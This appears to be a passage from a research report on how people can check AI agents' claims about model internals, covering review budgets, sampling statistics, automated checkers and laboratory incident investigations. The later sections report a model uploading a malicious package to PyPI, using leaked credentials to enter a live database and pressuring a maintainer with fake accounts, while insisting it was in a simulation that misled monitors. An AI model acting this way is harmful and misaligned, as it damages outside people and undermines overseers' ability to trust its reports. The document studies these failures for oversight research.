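A search found no studies that timed people as they checked an agent's claims about mechanisms. The closest study, *Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026), is from an unrelated field. Two staff members at a research hub checked an agent's reports on the impact of ten scholars' work. Their workbook showed each finding with its source and the agent's reasoning, and left out details that would burden them without helping them judge the findings. Each reviewer covered all ten scholars without seeing the other's ratings, and the researchers recorded the time per scholar and the reasons for rejecting findings.

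A similar study of circuit accounts would be easy to design. It would need a second group that read the same graphs by hand, because the impact study had no comparison group and so could not measure how much time the agent saved. It would also need some deliberately false claims, because a reviewer who finishes quickly may be overlooking errors.

Evidence from other areas of research suggests that checking takes a lot of time. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) describes groups of agents that worked for a few weeks on optimisation theory and physical science. Gusev and Bernal Neira estimate that they would need months to review the results. They also cite a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain, in which 46 per cent of those who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking its output. Most of them therefore keep at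 least three quarters of the time saved, but the survey relies on scientists' own reports and doesn't measure whether their checks are good enough.

### An analogy from code review

Software companies have more experience with this problem, and they keep records. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer asked for twice as many merged *pull requests* per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues normally review before it becomes part of the product. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI wrote about 90 per cent of the company's pull requests.

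The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its level in early 2025, while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5 times.

| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

These percentages understate the change because the total also grew. The share of changes without any human review rose from 11 to 32 per cent while the total grew to 3.1 times its earlier size, so the number of such changes grew roughly ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments on about three pull requests a month throughout, but approved about twice as many others without comment. The amount of careful reviewing per person apparently stayed roughly constant, and the additional pull requests were approved without comment or handled by software.

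The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, and AI-written changes were no more likely to need a quick bug fix than to lead to further features. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They can't rule out slower damage, because their measures miss outages, hidden defects and code that is hard to maintain.

The analogy with circuit accounts is loose. Code has automatic tests, and users complain when a program crashes. A false claim about a circuit breaks nothing, so nobody has a reason to return to it, and there is no count of reversals to watch. But most circuit claims don't go into a product, so a wrong one may do little harm. The company was also unusual in having unlimited budgets for AI tools. People probably respond to a growing queue of circuit accounts in the same way, by leaving more items entirely to software and approving more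 of the rest without comment. The count of finished items doesn't show this change.

### A budget for 1,000 graphs

The figures in this example are invented. An agent has written accounts of 1,000 graphs, each with 40 claims, and a reviewer needs ten minutes per claim. Checking everything would take

1,000 × 40 × 10 minutes = 400,000 minutes ≈ 6,667 hours

or about four years of one person's full-time work. Each graph would take 6 hours and 40 minutes, several times as long as a trained reader needs to understand it unaided. To compete with 90 minutes of reading by hand, the checks would have to average about two minutes, which is enough only for the easiest levels. The comparison is a little unfair to the agent, because a person who reads a graph by hand doesn't test 40 separate claims either.

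A random sample costs far less. Checking 300 claims takes 50 hours. If a share p of all claims is false and the reviewer recognises every false claim, the chance that all 300 pass is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This chance falls to 5 per cent when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

so a sample without errors shows, with 95 per cent confidence, that at most about 1 per cent of the claims are false. That could still be 400 claims. A single error in the sample would raise the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

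Reviewers also miss errors. If they catch only 60 per cent of them, the chance of finding an error in each sampled claim is 0.6p, and the limit becomes 0.0099 / 0.6, or about 1.7 per cent. There could then be as many as 660 or so false claims. To estimate the reviewers' catch rate, someone can slip 50 false claims into the sample, which takes about eight more hours. If the reviewers catch 30, their true catch rate is probably between 45 and 74 per cent, which puts the limit between 1.3 and 2.2 per cent. Invented errors may be easier to recognise than an agent's own, however, so even this range could be too low.

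The 50 hours also exclude the time a reviewer needs to get used to each graph. A random sample of 300 claims would come from about 259 different graphs, which would add 43 hours at ten minutes per graph. A reviewer could save time by checking all 320 claims from eight graphs instead, but this is much weaker evidence if errors cluster within graphs. For example, if the agent sometimes miscounts the tokens and then gets everything about that graph wrong, finding no errors in eight graphs would rule out only a failure rate above about 31 per cent of graphs.

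### Errors that a sample misses

A limit on the average error rate is useful for statistics that combine many claims, such as how often a model takes an intermediate step, but it gives little protection against one serious mistake. If exactly one of the 40,000 claims is false, the sample has a 0.75 per cent chance of including it. With ten false claims, the chance of including at least one is 7 per cent.

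The sample also gives a wrong label for a grammatical feature the same weight as a wrong conclusion about why a model refuses a request. People can correct for this by checking the important claims separately. If each of 1,000 accounts has one main conclusion, checking those conclusions for ten minutes each would take 167 hours, and searching properly for rival explanations, at an hour each, would take 1,000 hours. If a search narrows 1,000 graphs to ten, like the one by Patel and colleagues, people would need only 67 hours to check all 400 claims in those ten accounts, but the other 990 accounts would go unchecked.

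Checking a sample of sentences from an agent's account doesn't reveal what the agent left out. If the agent overlooks the shortcut from Dallas to Austin, its account will contain no false sentence about the shortcut to check. Lindsey and colleagues similarly warn that when their own method finds no problem in a model, this is only modest evidence that the model is safe, because there is a significant chance that they missed one.

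An agent that wanted to mislead its overseer would make its false claims hard to recognise, so reviewers' usual catch rate would not apply to them. If reviewers caught 5 per cent of such claims, they could check 300 claims and find no errors even if 20 per cent of the agent's claims were false.

### Replays and advance predictions

Linking every claim to a logged experiment can remove much of the checking work at the two easiest levels. A notebook like the one Goodfire gives its agents keeps the code next to its output, so a reviewer can rerun a step and compare the results. Software can do this for all 40,000 claims with almost no human time. At Neuronpedia's limit of 240 steering requests an hour, one rerun per claim would take about 167 hours.

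*Beyond fabrication* presents a checker that traces each reported number to the result it is supposed to describe. On new data, the claims it certified were nearly always traceable. But it failed to certify many traceable claims, and these made up most of the claims it left uncertified, so people can't assume that a claim that fails the check is untraceable. If the checker certified half of the 40,000 claims and each certification saved two minutes, people would save 667 hours, a tenth of the total.

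After a successful replay, the reviewer still has to trust that the log includes the failed attempts and that the code matches the agent's description. The replay also repeats any mistake in the setup, such as an intervention at the wrong token.

The next level of checking takes less time if the agent writes down its predictions before the experiment. Before suppressing the Texas features, an agent could record that the probability of "Austin" should fall by at least 15 percentage points, and by less than 5 when it makes an equally large change to unrelated features. The reviewer can then compare the two results with these thresholds instead of deciding afterwards what counts as success. Human researchers have done this only partly. Lindsey and colleagues fixed their labels in advance but did not formally register their hypotheses.

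A written rule helps only if somebody applies it. One agent in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* planned controls for its main result and, before seeing any results, wrote a rule for when it would have to qualify its claim. It was testing whether adding *embeddings*, lists of numbers that represent items, improved its predictions. In the controls, scrambling the embeddings or changing the random seed changed the results as much as the real embeddings did. The abstract still presented the improvement without applying the rule. After the review, the agent rewrote its main result to say it had not established that the embeddings improved its predictions. Software could enforce a numerical rule of this kind.

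The reviewer also has to trust that the agent made the prediction first, which a time stamp outside the agent's control can establish. It is harder to tell whether the prediction was risky. An agent can collect a long list of successes by registering outcomes that the graph already guarantees or that are likely under every explanation. Someone who understands the method therefore has to read the predictions, though this is quicker than reading all the results.

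### Other models as reviewers

A second model can read every claim for a small fraction of a person's cost, but it adds less if it misses the same errors as another reviewer. If two reviewers each catch 60 per cent of errors and their misses are independent, together they catch 84 per cent, and the limit from the 300-claim sample drops from 1.7 to 1.2 per cent. If they always miss the same errors, the second adds nothing. Reviewers from one model family all missed the confound in the city data, which is a reason to choose a second model from a different family, though models from different companies may still miss the same errors.

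False alarms determine how much time the second model saves. If it wrongly flags 5 per cent of 40,000 true claims, people have 2,000 flags to examine, which takes 333 hours. A model that rejects everything catches every error but saves no time. In Kirgis and colleagues' two research projects, the models identified many of the same limitations as the human experts and reliably rejected the agents' drafts. But the experts rejected both papers too, so the projects didn't test whether the models could recognise a good paper. A test on circuit accounts should therefore include sound accounts as well as faulty ones.

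Some systems check the research itself as well as the text. *The Story is Not the Science* describes one, MechEvalAgent, which evaluated 30 pieces of interpretability research, some by people and some by AI agents. Its results agreed with those of human experts, and it found 51 issues that human reviewers had overlooked, an average of 1.7 per piece. This is good evidence that a machine can find things people miss. The count does not show how serious the issues were or how many false alarms people had to dismiss.

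*FactReview* (2026) describes a system that runs code to check the claims in machine-learning papers. On the same claims and evidence from 300 papers, its error rate was 6.8 per cent, compared with 12.4 per cent for a language model given the complete rules for judging them. Its coverage was slightly lower, at 77.6 versus 80.9 per cent. A system can make fewer errors simply by leaving more cases undecided, and people then have to judge those cases.

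All of these systems require people to trust the checker instead of the agent. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that automation will not advance the field unless researchers also automate some of the evaluation, and that researchers do not yet have tools for evaluating the evaluators. Until they do, people can use the sampling budget to check 300 of the claims that the checker passed. This takes 50 hours and sets a limit on how many errors the checker lets through, but, as before, the sample can miss rare and important ones.

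### Keeping people able to check

All these estimates assume a supply of trained reviewers. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) argues that heavy reliance on AI can erode this kind of skill. It cites randomised experiments in which AI assistance impaired developers' understanding of a programming library they were learning and their ability to read and debug code, without making them much faster on average. Circuit reading may be similar. Reviewers presumably learn to spot a mechanism in ten minutes by reading many graphs by hand, and people who only approve agents' accounts would not get that practice.

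Bodkin and colleagues propose that independent auditors select pieces of AI research and development and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If the explanation is inadequate, work on that piece stops until they can give a better one. They would need to understand thoroughly how the work was designed and carried out, and be familiar with its main findings. They would not need to understand the internals of models better than the field in general does. A team could therefore pass by explaining how its agent ran an intervention and what the results were, even if it couldn't defend the agent's account of the circuit in detail.

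Laboratories could maintain the skill by having reviewers read a few randomly chosen graphs by hand before they open the agent's accounts. Ten graphs would take 10 to 20 hours when the method works. Reviewers would also notice when the agent had left out a path they had found, an error they could not find by checking a sample of its claims.

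## Use of agents and circuit evidence in laboratory investigations

When a laboratory examines a model before release or investigates why one did harm, nobody has planted the cause, so there is no known answer to check the findings against. Anthropic has published several detailed accounts of such investigations. It chose which cases to publish, so the accounts show what its methods can find but not how often those methods find nothing or mislead. In these accounts, language models do much of the searching and sorting, people decide what to test, and attribution graphs play a small part.

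### A graph in a pre-release audit

The clearest use of a graph comes from the pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) reports that automated behavioural auditing, of the kind Petri does, found cases in which the model ignored a tool's result. In one, a user asked the model to use a code tool to work out a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model answered 491 and did not mention the discrepancy. The answer alone does not show whether the model was correcting the tool, overlooking its result or deliberately hiding it.

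The researchers looked for the reason with a *natural language autoencoder* (NLA), which consists of two language models. A verbaliser V turns one of the target's activation vectors, h, into a short text, and a reconstructor R tries to recover the vector from that text alone. Training reduces the average of

‖h − R(V(h))‖²

so the text has to carry information about the activation. Nothing in this formula makes the text true or even readable. To keep it readable, the researchers first trained both models on summaries of ordinary text. The finished NLAs accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the activations.

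The NLA's texts suggested that Opus 4.6 had worked out 491 before calling the tool, then went back to that figure. They also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model registered the discrepancy at that point and had not planned to deceive.

NLA explanations often contain made-up details, so the researchers also built an attribution graph. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model processed the problem, and a feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's output. Both contributed to the final answer, but the "91" features contributed more. A direct test would be to suppress the "91" features and see whether the answer becomes 492. Even if it did, that would not explain why the model relied more on its own arithmetic than on the tool's output.

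In this audit, automated tests first found odd behaviour, and people turned to a graph only once they had a hypothesis about one token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest this order as a general workflow, using NLAs to generate hypotheses easily and more resource-intensive methods to test them. They also gave NLAs to an investigator agent in the reward-model game, which found the root cause more often than agents without them.

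In another case from the audit, the researchers could check their explanation outside the model. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. The idea that the user's first language was really this other language appeared repeatedly in the NLA's texts, long before the model switched. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt with an untranslated answer, and they found such examples. These are better evidence than agreement between two interpretability methods because anyone with access can read them. Retraining the model without them would show whether they caused the behaviour.

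Fraser-Taliente's team also used NLAs to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without writing so. They ran the NLA on 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript as "aware" if a language-model grader flagged any of the 50 texts. Two of the researchers graded 186 texts by hand and agreed with the grader on 97 per cent. However, a grader that wrongly flagged 3 per cent of texts at random would flag 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or 78 per cent, of all transcripts. Real coding sessions provided a more useful check. The grader flagged only 2 of 50 transcripts, so false alarms on that kind of text must be much rarer than 3 per cent.

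### Did the model believe it was in a simulation?

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests of their hacking ability. A longer assessment followed in September. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5, a model Anthropic offers only to selected partners, had to retrieve a secret from a fictional company's network. Its instructions said it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

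The model read that someone at the fictional company would regularly install a software package that did not exist yet. It created the package, put malicious code in it and uploaded it to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and one leaked its credentials, which the model used to enter a security company's live database. Throughout, the model wrote that it was in a simulation.

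Anthropic initially accepted this explanation and treated the incidents as closer to operational failures. In its September assessment, it withdrew that judgement and acknowledged that the model's own statements did not justify such strong claims. The new investigation was meant to determine whether Mythos 5 believed what it wrote.

Before that, people had to know which transcripts to read. An agent-based search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents but missed a set of transcripts that also had internet access and contained a fourth incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged transcripts. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as severe. Reading the first agent's findings more carefully could not have exposed the missed incident, because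 the first search did not cover those transcripts.

Researchers began with the model's written reasoning. They showed each tool result from the incident to fresh copies of Mythos 5, without the preceding transcript, and the copies judged 79 per cent of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly recognised such signs in about 1 per cent of cases. Anthropic attributes the difference to biased reasoning. The comparison exaggerates the bias somewhat, because the copies had to answer a direct question, whereas the original model could leave the matter unmentioned. The original had also read in its instructions that there was no internet access, which gave it a legitimate reason to suspect a simulation.

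To trace the change, the researchers stopped the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it decided to upload the package, the model said they might in about 88 per cent of its answers. That share fell to about 15 per cent by action 250 and was near zero when the package went online. It jumped to about 40 per cent after the software condensed the transcript for the second time. A belief based only on evidence about the network would hardly have changed at that point, so the jump supports the idea that the accumulated transcript was affecting the model's judgement.

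Other experiments changed the evidence and let the model continue. When the model was about to commit to the upload, adding signs of a real network increased how often it wrote that the target might be real, from about 11 to 88 per cent of runs, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed near 45 per cent. Only an explicit statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and the model still looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of runs.

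These results are good evidence that the model's stated belief did not keep the attack going. A further test suggests that momentum did. The model stopped in 90 per cent of runs when a reminder of the exercise's limits was the last thing in the transcript, and in 40 per cent when the reminder came three turns earlier.

Internal evidence came last and was given the least weight. Anthropic names NLAs and the *template lens* as its two main tools. The template lens measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation before a given word. On this lens, words such as "perhaps" scored highly at 11.6 per cent of token positions in sentences that called the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in matched text. For 44 of the 234 actions where the model wrote about a simulation, the NLA's texts indicated that the environment was real.

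In the 44 cases, the model was looking at a genuine checkout page or database, so the NLA might have described it as real because it looked real, rather than because the model had hidden doubts. Anthropic excluded cases with words about realism in the nearby text, but this doesn't rule out that explanation. Running the NLA on convincing simulations would show how often it describes them as real.

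The investigation of another model in the same assessment did include a control. This internal research model often said that it would not attack real targets, then carried on. NLA texts suggested rationalisation in 10 of the 210 answers where it did this, and in none where it acknowledged a real target and stopped. But the control may have been small. The figures come from 300 answers, and the model said it would not proceed in 225 of them. If the control consisted only of the other 15 of those 225, there would be a 48 per cent chance of finding no sign of rationalisation in it even if the underlying rate were the same.

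People chose the experiments, designed the language-model graders and read the outputs that the graders flagged. They could not check every output by hand, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than single percentages. A grader that is too strict will usually be too strict in both conditions. The researchers also trust written reasoning and follow-up answers more than the internal evidence, mainly because they have more experience interpreting that kind of text.

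The investigation concluded that Mythos 5 had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The internal evidence "weakly suggests" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. Anthropic found no single cause in the training. The investigation identified the circumstances that sustained the behaviour, but not the components that produced it.

### Who checked the result

Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript and agreed to an independent investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's access, initially for eight weeks, includes other transcripts and interviews with staff, who may share confidential information. Readers of the public transcript can check the quotations and dispute the interpretation, but they would need the model's activations to repeat the NLA analysis.

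Two organisations investigated a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of AISI's 43 runs of a hacking exercise. AISI (2026) reports that, in the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer to accept it.

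Anthropic and AISI both published their analyses on 23 October. Kumari summarises the main results in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. When Anthropic replayed the transcript from one point, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of runs, compared with 0 to 13 per cent for three other models. AISI found that the model continued even after being told repeatedly that its targets were real people with no connection to the test. In the earlier PyPI case, an explicit statement had stopped the original attack. The two cases used different transcripts and wording, so their results do not contradict each other, but the earlier result evidently does not hold for every attack.

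AISI is a useful check because it does not sell the model. However, it had a stake in the findings because it was investigating a failure in its own test, for which it had deliberately enabled internet access.

### Anthropic's new priorities

On 3 December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a change of direction that matches the methods in these investigations. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team's main aim had been to understand models fully by decomposing them into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the previous year, the team moved towards work likely to affect AI safety now or within 6 to 18 months. Its two applied aims are to monitor models for misalignment that they do not put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalise.

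One reason for the change is that models are getting better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. Lindsey cites Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and OpenAI's finding that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Another reason is that serious incidents have created demand for investigations the public can follow, and those investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

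Anthropic tested monitors that review a model's written reasoning after the event. They would have missed the attack in the PyPI incident because the model's insistence that it was in a simulation convinced them too. An agent that reads circuits could be misled in a similar way if it sees the target model's own explanation before it examines the internals.

Graph reading is better suited to finding a cause than to monitoring. A monitor has to cover a vast number of outputs, often while the model is still working, and a method that takes an hour or more per token cannot do that. Finding a cause often involves only a single output, but the length of modern transcripts is still an obstacle. Mythos 5 took nearly 1,900 actions, and reading one graph per action at 90 minutes each would take about 2,800 hours. Graph reading is practical when a faster method has already identified the decisive token,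 as NLAs did in the sum with the rigged tool.

None of the reasons described here is a finding that graphs misrepresent models. It is also unclear from them whether Anthropic thinks full decomposition failed, took too many resources or could wait. The difference matters for automation because automated readers would help if human time was the obstacle, but they would not supply features for computations that transcoders miss.

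The team's October update already fits the new direction. Its only new post, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, describes the J++ lens, an improved tool for reading the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers. The original lens measures how small changes in an activation affect the model's later values and averages the effects over many text positions. Some positions contribute mostly noise, so the new version sorts activations into clusters, does the calculation separately for each cluster and largely discards the clusters that give poor results. The new version showed the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably than the original.

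### Other laboratories

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given up the goal of complete reverse-engineering. Its post *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting with a concrete task and the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and reading a model's written reasoning, and designing something more complex only when these fail. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, the speaker says the team learned little in the first half of 2024 because it was improving scores for sparse autoencoders without asking whether the autoencoders were useful for anything.

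DeepMind's standard requires a graph to reveal something that a few questions to the model would not. The PyPI investigation partly supports this standard, since the strongest evidence came from edited transcripts and follow-up questions. It also shows why simple methods may not suffice for long, because the model's written reasoning had misled both a monitor and Anthropic in its first account.

OpenAI's finding about GPT-6 Astra concerns how well a model's written reasoning can be monitored and is not a position on circuits. The best evidence of Transluce's and Goodfire's views is what they build. Transluce's ADAG and Goodfire's notebooks for agents suggest that both organizations expect automated explanation to be useful, but a released tool is not evidence that an explanation has held up in a real investigation.

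### Asking about activations directly

The main alternative to reading a graph is to ask an activation oracle. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) train such models to take activations as input alongside a plain-language question. In their example, the target model is playing Taboo with the secret word "tree", and the oracle identifies both the word and the aim of the game. Even narrowly trained oracles could handle tasks rather different from those in their training, and more varied training data consistently improved them.

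An oracle's standard training uses conversations about activations, yes-or-no classification tasks, and a task in which it predicts the text before or after the tokens whose activations it receives. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) describes a problem with the last task. Because the task teaches the oracle to reconstruct text, the oracle may recover the surrounding text from an activation and then work out the answer itself from that text.

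On the Dallas prompt, for instance, an oracle might recover the words "the state containing Dallas" and answer "Texas" from its own stored information about Dallas. It would give the same answer whether or not the target had represented Texas. A fairer test would use questions the target gets wrong. If the target places a city in the wrong state, an oracle that reads the target's conclusion should give that wrong state, while one that reconstructs the text will probably give the right one.

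*Building Better Activation Oracles* proposes a better set of conversations, activations from several layers and positions, and training on text generated by the target model. These changes only partly solve the problems. According to the paper, a better version of the text-prediction task would probably bring the largest gains, if researchers can find one.

In *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025), an encoder compresses the target model's activations into a few active concepts, and a decoder has to use these concepts to predict the text that follows. Training needs no labelled examples, only passages from the web. Each passage is divided into three consecutive parts, and the decoder learns to predict the last one. Some concepts tend to become permanently inactive, so the researchers added a penalty to prevent this. Without it, the concepts' interpretability and coverage stopped improving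 or even declined.

With such a decoder, a person can inspect the concepts behind an answer. If the answer is that the target model is representing Texas, but no active concept relates to places, the answer is suspect. The concepts are still only a list, like the labels in Patel and colleagues' pipeline. They do not show whether one concept leads to another or whether the target model uses them.

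| Method | What a checker receives | What a checker can test | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution graph | Features and weighted edges behind one output | Each label and each step, by intervention | Anything hidden by pruning, error nodes or frozen attention |
| Activation oracle | An answer to a question | The answer as a whole, with changed prompts or questions | Whether the oracle read the conclusion or worked it out |
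| Predictive concept decoder | An answer and the active concepts | Whether the concepts support the answer | Whether the target uses the concepts |
| Natural language autoencoder | A description of one activation | Claims about the prompt, and the effect of an edited description | Which claims about the model's thinking are true |

A direct answer from an oracle takes a few model calls, while a graph takes a trained reader an hour or two. The two differ less in the effort needed to check them. If an oracle's answer is that a model reached Austin through Texas, a careful reviewer still has to change "Texas" and see whether the model's output changes, and the oracle does not supply a feature to change. A graph does, and if one of its steps is wrong, the reviewer can keep the others.

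NLAs come closer to a graph in this respect, because people can edit their text and convert it back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this while Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet that it normally ended with "rabbit". They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the NLA's description, then pushed the model's activations in the direction of the difference. When the push was strong enough, the usual rhyme disappeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The intervention succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines made little sense. The result supports the claim that the model had planned its rhyme, but it does not show how the plan led to the final word, because the edit changed several ideas at once.
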